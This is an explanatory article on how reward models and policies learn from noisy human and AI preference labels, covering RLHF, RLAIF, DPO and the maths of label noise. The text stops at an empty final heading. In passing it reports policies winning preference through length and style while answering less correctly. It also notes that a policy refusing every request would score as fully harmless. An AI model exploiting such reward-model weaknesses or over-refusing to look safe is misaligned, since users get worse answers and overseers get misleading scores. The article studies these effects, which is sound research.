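# Why models trained on noisy AI preference labels can outperform models trained on human labels

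## Preference labels, reward models and three meanings of "outperform"

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further so that its responses suit the people who use it. Much of that later training uses preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a labeler judged better. For years the labelers were people, usually contractors. Today the labeler is often another language model, which costs far less and makes many mistakes. Yet in some experiments, a model trained on AI labels has scored as well as one trained on human labels, or better. How surprising that is depends on how good the human labels were and on exactly what scored better than what.

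### From a choice to a score

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave labelers a Reddit post with two short summaries and asked which was better. They published 64,832 of these comparisons. Anthropic built its HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") from conversations. Crowdworkers saw two possible replies from an assistant and chose the more helpful and honest one, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behavior (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

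*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, reproduces one case from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of chatbots. The question is who the South African president is. One response is only the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The person preferred the second. The label records only that choice, not whether the name, the caution or the length decided it.

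To train on such choices, researchers need a rule that links them to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward *r(x, y)*, and that the chance of preferring one response grows with its lead over the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

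When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The model therefore allows for some wrong choices, mostly between responses with similar rewards.

To build a reward model, developers take a language model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number, and adjust the whole until preferred responses ($y_w$) outscore rejected ones ($y_l$). They do this by minimizing

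$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the absolute level of the reward has no meaning, as Liu and colleagues point out. If five people vote on a pair and developers keep only the majority label, the loss also treats a 3–2 split the same as a 5–0 vote. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem.

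### SFT, RLHF, RLAIF and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first and uses no preference labels. Developers show the model prompts with good responses and train it to reproduce each response token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The policy π is the language model that writes the responses. All later steps start from the model produced by SFT, which also serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

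In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply preference labels, developers train a reward model on them, and the policy then practices writing responses that score well:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy would move toward responses unlike any the reward model was trained on, where its scores are unreliable.

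Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labeler with an AI model and can leave the rest of the training process unchanged. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) give a language model the instructions, the prompt and both responses, then record the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token. They repeat this with the responses in reverse order and average the results, because models tend to favor a response based on its position. This produces a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4, which gives the reward model more information than a simple choice would.

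Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the known solution of the RLHF objective: the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. They solve this for the reward, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

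The awkward term *Z(x)*, a sum over all possible responses, is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels as soon as this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

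Here *h(y)* measures, on a log scale, how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference. The model trained on the labels, called the learner, is therefore a reward model in RLHF and RLAIF and the policy in DPO.

Preference training is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) describes it alongside SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference labels cover what those two stages don't, mostly style and tastes that are hard to write down, and Lambert describes preference data as noisier than SFT data.

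### The preference a label is supposed to report

All these methods treat a label as evidence about something else, which Rafailov and colleagues assume is a latent reward *r\** that generates people's choices. The truly preferred response in a pair is then the one with the higher *r\**, a label is an error if it picks the other response, and the noise rate is the probability of such an error. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) uses this definition in experiments where a large reward model, called a gold reward model, stands in for *r\**, so the true preferences are known. Nobody can observe *r\** in real people, and it may not exist.

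Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded judgments don't reflect a settled preference. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Someone gave 87 one time and 54 another to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because its balance seemed like a virtue at first and like evasion later. Labelers can also interpret the same word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, even if each rates consistently.

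People can also disagree for good reasons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from labeling mistakes; for example, one user wants the detailed answer and another finds it too long. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) relabeled a sample of HH-RLHF and examined why their own three labelers disagreed on some pairs. They attributed 37% of the cases to different thresholds for the same fault, 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective questions, which leaves about 6% for everything else, including plain slips. On pairs like these, a single *r\** is at best an average over people, and treating the minority's labels as noise means deciding whom the model should serve.

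Huang and colleagues assume that a true preference exists for each pair, but treat it as a statistical summary of conflicting votes rather than the one correct answer. That seems reasonable, but it means that accuracy is always measured against a particular reference, such as a panel of experts or a gold reward model, and a different reference gives a different noise rate. The problem is smaller when one response is plainly worse, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is true of many comparisons.

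### How often people agree

Most of the evidence on human labels consists of agreement rates, the share of pairs on which two sources of labels choose the same response. Random guessing gives 50%. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored them throughout. On the subset they checked most closely, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, two labelers agreed on 72% of pairs. Rates ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. When researchers discussed a comparison first, they agreed about 95% of the time, so either much of the earlier disagreement came from overlooking something or people yield to each other in discussion.

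*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a later OpenAI project, reports agreement in the same range, with 72.6% among the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. Agreement depends partly on the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when they gave one overall preference, but on 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged each separately. Agreement looks lowest in the oldest paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where an author and a labeler agreed on 38% of Reddit summaries, but they chose among four options, so guessing would give 25%.

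Agreement of 73% does not mean that 27% of the labels are wrong. Suppose two labelers err independently, each at rate ε. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

An agreement rate of 73% then corresponds to a noise rate of 16%, and 63% to a noise rate of about 25%. These figures assume that labelers make errors independently. Labelers who make the same mistake also agree, so the real noise may be higher. As a rough check, when Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three labelers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Independent errors would have raised it to about 78%, so the assumption roughly holds for their data.

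Recent figures vary more widely. Human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), and in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) people who relabeled without AI tools matched the project's verified human labels 81% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows that a single person's choices can also change. Ten people saw the same pairs again after three days and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and people could also answer "about the same", which makes a match harder.

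Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers rated each of 10,461 comparisons on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items, but ties account for part of that, so the figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 73%. A cleaner test uses the 2,885 items on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. Independent errors at the 16% rate would produce roughly 7%, so the 9.2% is weaker evidence than it first appears that experts and crowdworkers have different tastes.

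The most quoted figure for label noise concerns HH-RLHF. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, for example, cite concerns that more than 25% of its labels are noise. Nobody has counted errors across the whole dataset. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on it and found that the average score favored the response the labeler had rejected on about 25% of the training pairs. This method finds labels that do not fit the rest, so it cannot distinguish a minority preference from a mistake. The relabeling by Yeh and colleagues is more direct but small. Three members of their lab went through 160 pairs, contradicted the original label on 25% and called both responses bad on another 25%, an answer the original crowdworkers could not give. Sampling error alone is about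 seven percentage points either way. Both methods are imperfect, but each gives an estimate of about a quarter.

AI labels do not look clearly noisier than human labels. Gao and colleagues collected published noise rates of 19–37% for human labels on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and 15–42% for AI labels on several datasets. Some of the AI rates measure disagreement with human labels, so a correct AI label counts as an error when the human label is wrong.

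### Three claims behind one word

When people report that AI labels "outperform", they may mean any of these:

- A learner is more accurate than its own labels.
- A learner trained on AI labels is more accurate than one trained on human labels.
- A policy trained through AI labels writes better responses than one trained through human labels.

A model can outperform another in any one of these three senses without doing so in the other two. Suppose a test set has 100 pairs of responses, each with a known right answer. In 60 pairs, one response contains a factual error. In the other 40, both responses are correct, but one is padded and the shorter one is better. The learner picks up one rule for each kind of pair, following the majority of the labels. It therefore gets every factual pair right if its labeler is right on 70% of them, but always prefers padding if its labeler is right on 40%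 of the padded pairs. Suppose also that the starting policy almost never makes factual errors, so further training can only make it more or less wordy.

| The only true claim | AI labels right on facts / padding | AI labels right, of 100 | Learner from AI labels | Human labels right on facts / padding | Human labels right, of 100 | Learner from human labels | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
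| Learner beats its own labels | 70% / 40% | 58 | 60 | 70% / 70% | 70 | 100 | from human labels |
| AI-trained learner beats human-trained learner | 90% / 40% | 70 | 60 | 40% / 90% | 60 | 40 | from human labels |
| AI-trained policy writes better | 40% / 90% | 60 | 40 | 90% / 40% | 70 | 60 | from AI labels |

In the top row, the learner from AI labels gains 18 pairs by correcting scattered mistakes about facts and loses 16 by always preferring padding where the labels only leaned towards it. It ends up more accurate than its labels but far less accurate than the learner from human labels. In the middle row, the AI labeler is stronger on facts, which make up most of the test, so its learner is more accurate. But the policy already had its facts right, so all it learns from these labels is to pad. The bottom row swaps the two labelers, and a learner that gets 60 of 100 pairs wrong produces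 the better writer. Real learners don't behave this neatly, but for them too, accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is different from usefulness to a particular policy.

The claims also need different evidence. To test either claim about accuracy, researchers need a reference more reliable than the labels they are comparing. Lee and colleagues score their AI labeler by how often it matches the human label, which shows whether AI can imitate people cheaply. Human labels score 100% on that measure by definition, so no AI labeler can beat them on it. To test the claim about policies, evaluators compare two policies' responses to the same prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which they prefer one policy's response to the other's, so 50% is a tie. Lee and colleagues report win rates separately, and a high win rate doesn't by itself show how accurate the labels were.

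## What happened when AI labels replaced human labels

In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google ran one of the most direct tests of human labels against AI labels. They trained one policy on existing response pairs with the original human labels and a second on the same pairs relabeled by a language model, then asked people which policy wrote better. Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI project had trained on a mixture of human and AI labels without comparing them.

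### A head-to-head test with human judges

The experiment covered three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, using OpenAI's comparisons, and helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, using two parts of HH-RLHF. All the models came from Google's PaLM 2 family. The large PaLM 2 L supplied the AI labels, and the much smaller PaLM 2 XS was the basis for the reward models and the policies. The human-label and AI-label setups differed only in their labels and in the starting checkpoint of one reward model.

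For the first two tasks, evaluators ranked several responses to each prompt and could not declare a tie. On summaries, they preferred the RLAIF policy to the SFT model 71% of the time and the RLHF policy to the SFT model 73% of the time. On helpfulness, the figures were 63% and 64% for RLAIF and RLHF respectively. When Lee and colleagues compared the two policies directly, RLAIF won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. The evaluators judged about 2,000 prompts across all the experiments, so the study could have missed a difference of a few points.

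Part of the gain over SFT came from length. Summaries averaged 164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, but only 132 for SFT. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the preferred response from the ratio of the two lengths, then used its prediction for equal lengths. The win rates over SFT on summaries dropped to 59% for RLAIF and 61% for RLHF. RLAIF's win rate against RLHF became 47% on summaries and 50% on helpfulness, so length had inflated both policies' results about equally.

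AI labels clearly beat human labels only on harmlessness. Evaluators rated each response separately for this task because the two responses in many pairs were equally safe. They rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. After a correction for length, the figures were 91%, 78% and 64%. A policy that refused every request would score 100% on this measure, so these results don't show that the RLAIF policy's answers were more useful.

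AI judgment also played a small part in choosing the policies, including the RLHF policy trained on human labels. Each training run produced several candidate checkpoints, and the researchers picked one partly by having a language model compare each checkpoint's responses with the SFT model's.

### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels in all three tasks: 74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, 67.8% against 76.0% for helpfulness, and 69.7% against 72.1% for harmlessness. Yet the policies trained with the AI-label reward models performed as well as or better than those trained with the human-label reward models.

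One reason may be that the test favors human labels. The held-out labels come from the same source as the human training labels, so a reward model can raise its score by learning those labelers' habits, including their mistakes. The reward models trained on AI labels lacked this advantage. Whatever the reason, this experiment doesn't support the claim that a learner trained on AI labels is more accurate, even though its policies did well.

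Lee and colleagues also compared two ways of asking PaLM 2 L for labels on summaries. A short prompt asked which summary was better. A detailed prompt defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, and had the model explain its reasoning before choosing. Three measures of the result disagree:

| Measure | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Labels' agreement with people | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 77.9% | 74.2% |
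| Policy's win rate over SFT | 63% | 67% |

In a direct comparison, evaluators preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction. Choosing between the prompts by reward-model accuracy would have led to the less preferred policy, though this comparison covers only one pair of policies.

One result in the same study hints that a reward model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. When PaLM 2 XS labeled the summaries, it agreed with people 62.7% of the time, and a reward model trained on its labels agreed with people 66.4% of the time. But the first figure is for training pairs that human labelers had judged with high confidence, and the second is for held-out pairs. Confident pairs are usually easier, so the true gain could be larger than 3.7 points. With PaLM 2 L as the labeler, however, the reward model scored lower than its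 labels on helpfulness (67.8% against 69.1%) and harmlessness (69.7% against 72.1%), again on different pairs. Researchers would have to score the labels and the reward model on the same pairs to know which is more accurate.

### A larger labeler and a weak starting point

PaLM 2 L is far larger than the policy it helped train. Its labels may have worked because they transferred a stronger model's knowledge to the policy, and if so, the result is little evidence about cheap, error-prone labelers. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 XS, a labeler the same size as the policy. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) also studies replacing human labels with feedback from a weak model.

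PaLM 2 XS is a poor labeler. It agreed with human labels about 15 points less often than PaLM 2 L did. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, it chose the same position again in 56% of cases, compared with 18% for PaLM 2 L. Averaging the two orders cancels much of this bias and leaves soft labels nearer to 50–50. The policy trained on these labels still did almost as well as the one trained on PaLM 2 L's labels. It beat SFT 68% of the time, compared with 71%, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). After the length correction, both scored 59%.

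This result weakens, but does not rule out, the explanation that the gains came only from a bigger labeler. The small labeler and the policy were different models, since the labeler had general instruction training and the policy had supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries. Evaluators also did not directly compare the policy trained with the same-size labeler against the RLHF policy.

A further experiment on helpfulness did use the same checkpoint as the labeler and the initial policy. It used direct RLAIF, in which the labeler rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model. The trained policy beat its starting point 66% of the time. On summaries, direct RLAIF beat the same-size policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction. If the reward model had helped mainly by averaging out the small labeler's mistakes, removing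 it should have hurt. However, direct RLAIF has the separate advantage of scoring the policy's current responses, whereas the reward model learned from older ones.

The other weakness in many reports of RLAIF is the SFT model they use for comparison. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that popular training recipes used GPT-3.5 to write the SFT examples and the stronger GPT-4 to supply the preference labels, so preference training may only have been making up for mediocre examples. To test this, they trained several open models on the same prompts in two ways. The first was SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, followed by DPO on GPT-4's labels for the rest. The second was SFT alone, on answers written by GPT-4.

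Adding preference training on GPT-4's labels to SFT on GPT-3.5's answers improved most models by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 had written the SFT examples, adding its preference labels helped little or not at all. Experiments with Claude in GPT-4's place gave a similar result. The evaluation should have favored preference training, since the same model, with the same prompt, gave the labels and judged the final responses.

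Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on which responses the labeler sees. In a toy problem with 100 possible answers, they placed a teacher's answers around the 80th percentile of quality and a student's around the 40th. Preference training improved the student, but copying the teacher improved it more, because the student's own pairs contained no excellent answers for the labeler to prefer. The base model also mattered. Mistral 7B reached a 71.1% win rate when trained on preferences between its own responses and 68.5% when the responses came from the weaker Llama 7B. Llama 7B stayed below 50% with either dataset.

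These results cast doubt on large gains over SFT, including those in Google's experiment. Its SFT summarizer had learned from summaries by Reddit users, and evaluators preferred the RLAIF and RLHF summaries to these originals 79% and 80% of the time. Both policies were therefore compared with a weak baseline. The tie between RLAIF and RLHF is more reliable, because both started from the same SFT model. Sharma and colleagues used no human labels and warn against applying their conclusion to RLHF. People often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one, so human preferences may add something that human-written examples lack.

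### Preferred more often, satisfactory less often

The new policy's answers may have become less correct even when human judges prefer them. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent used ChatGPT to label nine responses to each of 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English. Evaluators preferred the policy's responses more often after training, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. The researchers attribute the increase in preference to style and the drop in satisfaction to factual and reasoning errors.

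ChatGPT's labels make this plausible. Human checkers reviewed samples and found that its choices were right on 78% of open questions but only 56% of math problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions. It tended to favor detailed, attractive answers even when they were wrong. Li and colleagues then gave it the correct answers to the math and multiple-choice questions and had it check correctness first, which raised its accuracy to 80% on math and 82% on multiple choice. They also added training examples to make the policy safer. The new policy's satisfaction rate was 2.08 points higher than before preference training, and its answers were still preferred in direct comparisons.

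The test set had only 240 prompts, so the fall amounts to 11 responses and the rise to 5. The label accuracies are firmer evidence because they come from 500 pairs per category. They show that an AI labeler can be quite accurate on one kind of prompt and no better than chance on another.

### Mixing human and AI labels

AI labels are much cheaper than human labels, which is a good reason to use them even when the resulting models perform only equally well. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices and a human label cost $0.67, excluding the cost of training annotators or setting up the AI labeler. For a Tencent prompt with nine responses, AI labeling cost ¥0.32, while Li and colleagues put the cost of human labeling at about ¥150. Their rate of ¥6.3 per pair, however, would make it ¥227 for all 36 pairs. With a gap this large, developers can use AI for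 most labels and pay people for the rest.

Simply pooling human and AI labels did not help at Google. A policy trained on both beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone in the same experiment, and the two policies performed equally well when compared directly.

Choosing which pairs people label may work better. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label a dataset and trained a reward model on the results. They then looked for pairs on which the reward model was unsure or disagreed with GPT-4o's label, and used human labels for some of these. After several rounds, the final reward model relabeled the whole dataset for DPO. The method used human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of the Reddit summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the policies against an SFT model:

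| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF: win rate over SFT | Reddit summaries: win rate over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Models trained only on AI labels did clearly worse than models trained on human labels on HH-RLHF, and came within a point of them on summaries. Models trained on a targeted mix of AI and human labels did better than models trained only on human labels on both. Xu and colleagues think this is because their method filters out noisy labels, which the all-human dataset keeps. If they are right, a reward model produced better training labels than people did, but a lead of about two points is weak evidence unless the test sets contain thousands of prompts.

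Without any new human labels, five rounds of filtering and retraining raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7% on HH-RLHF and from 74.7% to 75.2% on summaries. With targeted human labels, accuracy rose to 87.7% and 83.7%, respectively. The reward model could locate many of GPT-4o's mistakes, but people had to correct them.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reached a similar conclusion about reward models. An early stage of the project compared several ways of checking preference pairs from public datasets. Checking by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labeled added 0.9 points to the score from language models alone.

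Much of the value of human checking came from the tools annotators used, some of which were AI. Annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had written guidance for each pair, and to 3.2 points when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well.

The team used this mixture of human checks and AI labeling to select 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. When the team added discarded pairs with their labels reversed, the average rose to 88.6, so many of the original labels on those pairs were probably wrong. The benchmarks measure how well a reward model chooses between responses, not how well a policy writes them.

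### A comparison from 2026

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used much noisier labels. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on 500 human-labeled pairs. The probe then labeled 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, matching the human labels only 57–62% of the time. They tested whether a policy trained on the probe's labels could compete with one trained on all 50,000 human labels.

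When the policies were trained with DPO, human judges preferred the probe-trained policy in about 21% of comparisons and the human-trained policy in 61–65%. But when Llama 3.2 3B was trained with IPO, a variant of DPO designed to fit the labels less closely, the probe-trained policy won 76.2% of comparisons and lost 19.0%.

The evidence for this win by noisy labels is fragile. The judges saw about 250 pairs across six comparisons, or roughly 40 each. When an automatic judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, compared the same two policies on 500 prompts, the probe-trained policy won 34.4% of the time and lost 44.8%. It also scored below the SFT model it started from. With the larger Qwen 3 14B as the policy, IPO with probe labels won by 84.6% to 14.0% under the automatic judge. But on another dataset, Nectar, IPO policies trained on random labels beat those trained on probe labels for all five models, so a good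 result with IPO is poor evidence that the labels are good.

The DPO results give a more useful estimate of the value of noisy labels. Galatolo and Beloucif kept the probe's 500 human labels fixed and trained the competing policy on more and more human labels. That policy usually took the lead somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels. So 50,000 noisy labels were about as useful as perhaps a couple of thousand human ones, which is well above the 500 used for the probe but far below 50,000.

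### Wins, ties and losses

The table covers only experiments that compare AI or mixed labels with human labels. A win means the AI or mixed labels performed better.

| Study and task | Labeler | Judge | AI or mixed labels against human labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | PaLM 2 L | People | 50% win rate; 47% after length correction | Tie |
| Lee and colleagues, helpfulness | PaLM 2 L | People | 52% win rate; 50% after length correction | Tie |
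| Lee and colleagues, harmlessness | PaLM 2 L | People | 88% harmless against 76% | Win |
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | PaLM 2 XS | People | 68% over SFT against 73% | No direct comparison |
| Xu and colleagues, HH-RLHF | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% over SFT against 55.7% | Loss |
| Xu and colleagues, summaries | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.2% over SFT against 60.2% | Near tie |
| Xu and colleagues, both tasks | GPT-4o plus 6–7% human labels | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ahead by 2.4 and 2.1 points | Narrow win for mixed labels |
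| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, checking of preference pairs | Several language models | Reward-model benchmarks | Gain of 0.1 points against 2.3 | Loss |
| Galatolo and Beloucif, HH-RLHF with DPO | Probe trained on 500 human labels | People | About 21% wins, 61–65% losses | Loss |
| Galatolo and Beloucif, HH-RLHF with IPO, Llama 3.2 3B | Probe trained on 500 human labels | People; Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.2% wins, 19.0% losses; 34.4% wins, 44.8% losses | Judges disagree |

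## Random noise: how a learner becomes more accurate than its labels

A learner can become more accurate than its training labels because random mistakes tend to cancel out. Lee and colleagues may have seen this. Their reward model agreed with people 66.4% of the time after training on labels that agreed with people 62.7% of the time, though the two figures come from different pairs. A short calculation shows why the mistakes tend to cancel and how many extra labels a developer needs to make up for a given noise rate.

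### How the right answer survives

Take one pair of responses, and let *p* be the probability that a labeler who makes no random mistakes calls the first response better. On close pairs *p* may be well short of 0 or 1, because careful people disagree. Now suppose chance reverses each label with probability ε. A label can then favor the first response in two ways: the original label favored it and stayed as it was, or the original favored the second response and flipped. Together these give

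$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

where *q* is the chance of seeing a label for the first response. Subtracting one half from both sides makes the result easier to see:

$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

As long as ε is below one half, *q* and *p* lie on the same side of one half. If 90% of the original labels favor the first response and the noise rate is 30%, then 66% of the noisy labels favor it, so the majority is smaller but still correct. At a noise rate of 50% the labels carry no information, and above 50% a learner learns to prefer the wrong response.

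A learner becomes more accurate than its labels only if it always chooses the response that its labels are more likely to favor. Suppose the first of two responses is plainly better and 70% of the labels favor it. A learner that has estimated this 70% and always picks the more likely response is right every time. If it instead picked the first response at random 70% of the time, it would be only as accurate as its labels. A reward model always picks the response it estimates is more likely to be favored when someone uses it to rank two responses.

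Noise still changes the scores. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the gap between two rewards towards log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). At 25% noise, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.47, a true gap of 3 shrinks to 0.98, and no gap can exceed 1.1. In RLHF, smaller gaps act much like a heavier penalty β, so the policy stays closer to its starting point.

The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with each other. If response A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 2, the noisy labels imply gaps of 0.47 and 0.80, which sum to 1.27, but they imply a gap of only 0.98 between A and C. A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't match all three gaps. When the data contain every comparison equally often, the fitted scores still rank the responses correctly. When some comparisons appear more often than others, the fitted scores can put close responses in the wrong order, however many labels there are.

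### Three assumptions

The derivation assumes that labels flip at the same rate whichever response is better. A labeler who favors the first response breaks this assumption. Suppose such a labeler reverses 10% of the labels that should favor the first response and 40% of those that should favor the second. On a pair where 70% of careful people would choose the second response, 55% of the labels favor the first, and more data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Shuffling the order of the responses solves the problem, because labels then flip at the average rate of 25% whichever response is better.

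The errors must also be independent. If many labelers misread an instruction in the same way, their errors don't cancel out.

The third assumption is that the learner treats similar pairs alike, so that a correct label on one pair can outweigh a wrong label on another. This is necessary because most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so no other labels on that pair can outvote a wrong one. A learner that memorized every label would be exactly as accurate as the labels on those pairs and would have no basis for predicting preferences on new ones.

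Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, asked how an algorithm could find an approximately correct rule when some of its examples carry the wrong label. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits them with bringing random label noise into learning theory. They showed that an algorithm can estimate the noise rate even if it knows only that the rate is below one half. They also found a limit that the derivation above does not cover. Searching for the right rule can be computationally intractable even when the labels contain enough information to identify it, though they gave efficient methods for some classes of rules.

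*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) shows how to adjust a training loss when the chance of a label being flipped depends on the correct answer, as it does for the labeler who favors whichever response comes first.

### How many more labels noise requires

Noise shrinks the majority by a factor of 1 − 2ε. With fewer labels, chance can easily hide a small majority. The random variation in a share estimated from *n* labels falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, so to detect a majority half as large with the same confidence, a learner needs four times as many labels. In general the number of labels needed grows roughly as

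$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

| Noise rate | Labels needed, relative to noiseless labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 16% | 2.2 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 33.6% | 9 times |
| 39.4% | 22 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

Im and Li reach the same factor in a theoretical analysis of DPO and related methods. They find that the data needed grows at least as fast as this factor when the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example overlap heavily. If the representations are well separated and there is enough data, the error stays close to zero until the noise rate is near one half.

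Galatolo and Beloucif's experiment allows a rough check of the formula. Their probe's labels differed from human labels on 38–43% of pairs, and 50,000 of them were about as useful for DPO as 1,000 to 2,500 human labels. The formula predicts they would be worth 1,000 to 2,900. The match may be partly luck, because the probe's mistakes weren't random and the human labels contain mistakes too.

Random noise alone can't explain why AI labels would outperform human labels, because a model learns less from the noisier of two equally large sets of labels on the same pairs. AI labels can do better if they are less noisy or if developers buy more of them. Lee and colleagues estimate that one human label costs as much as 11 AI labels. At that price, if a quarter of human labels are random errors, an AI labeler could be wrong on about 42% of pairs and still provide as much information per dollar. That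 calculation leaves out the cost of producing the extra pairs and holds only if the AI's errors are random too.

### Learning as a majority vote

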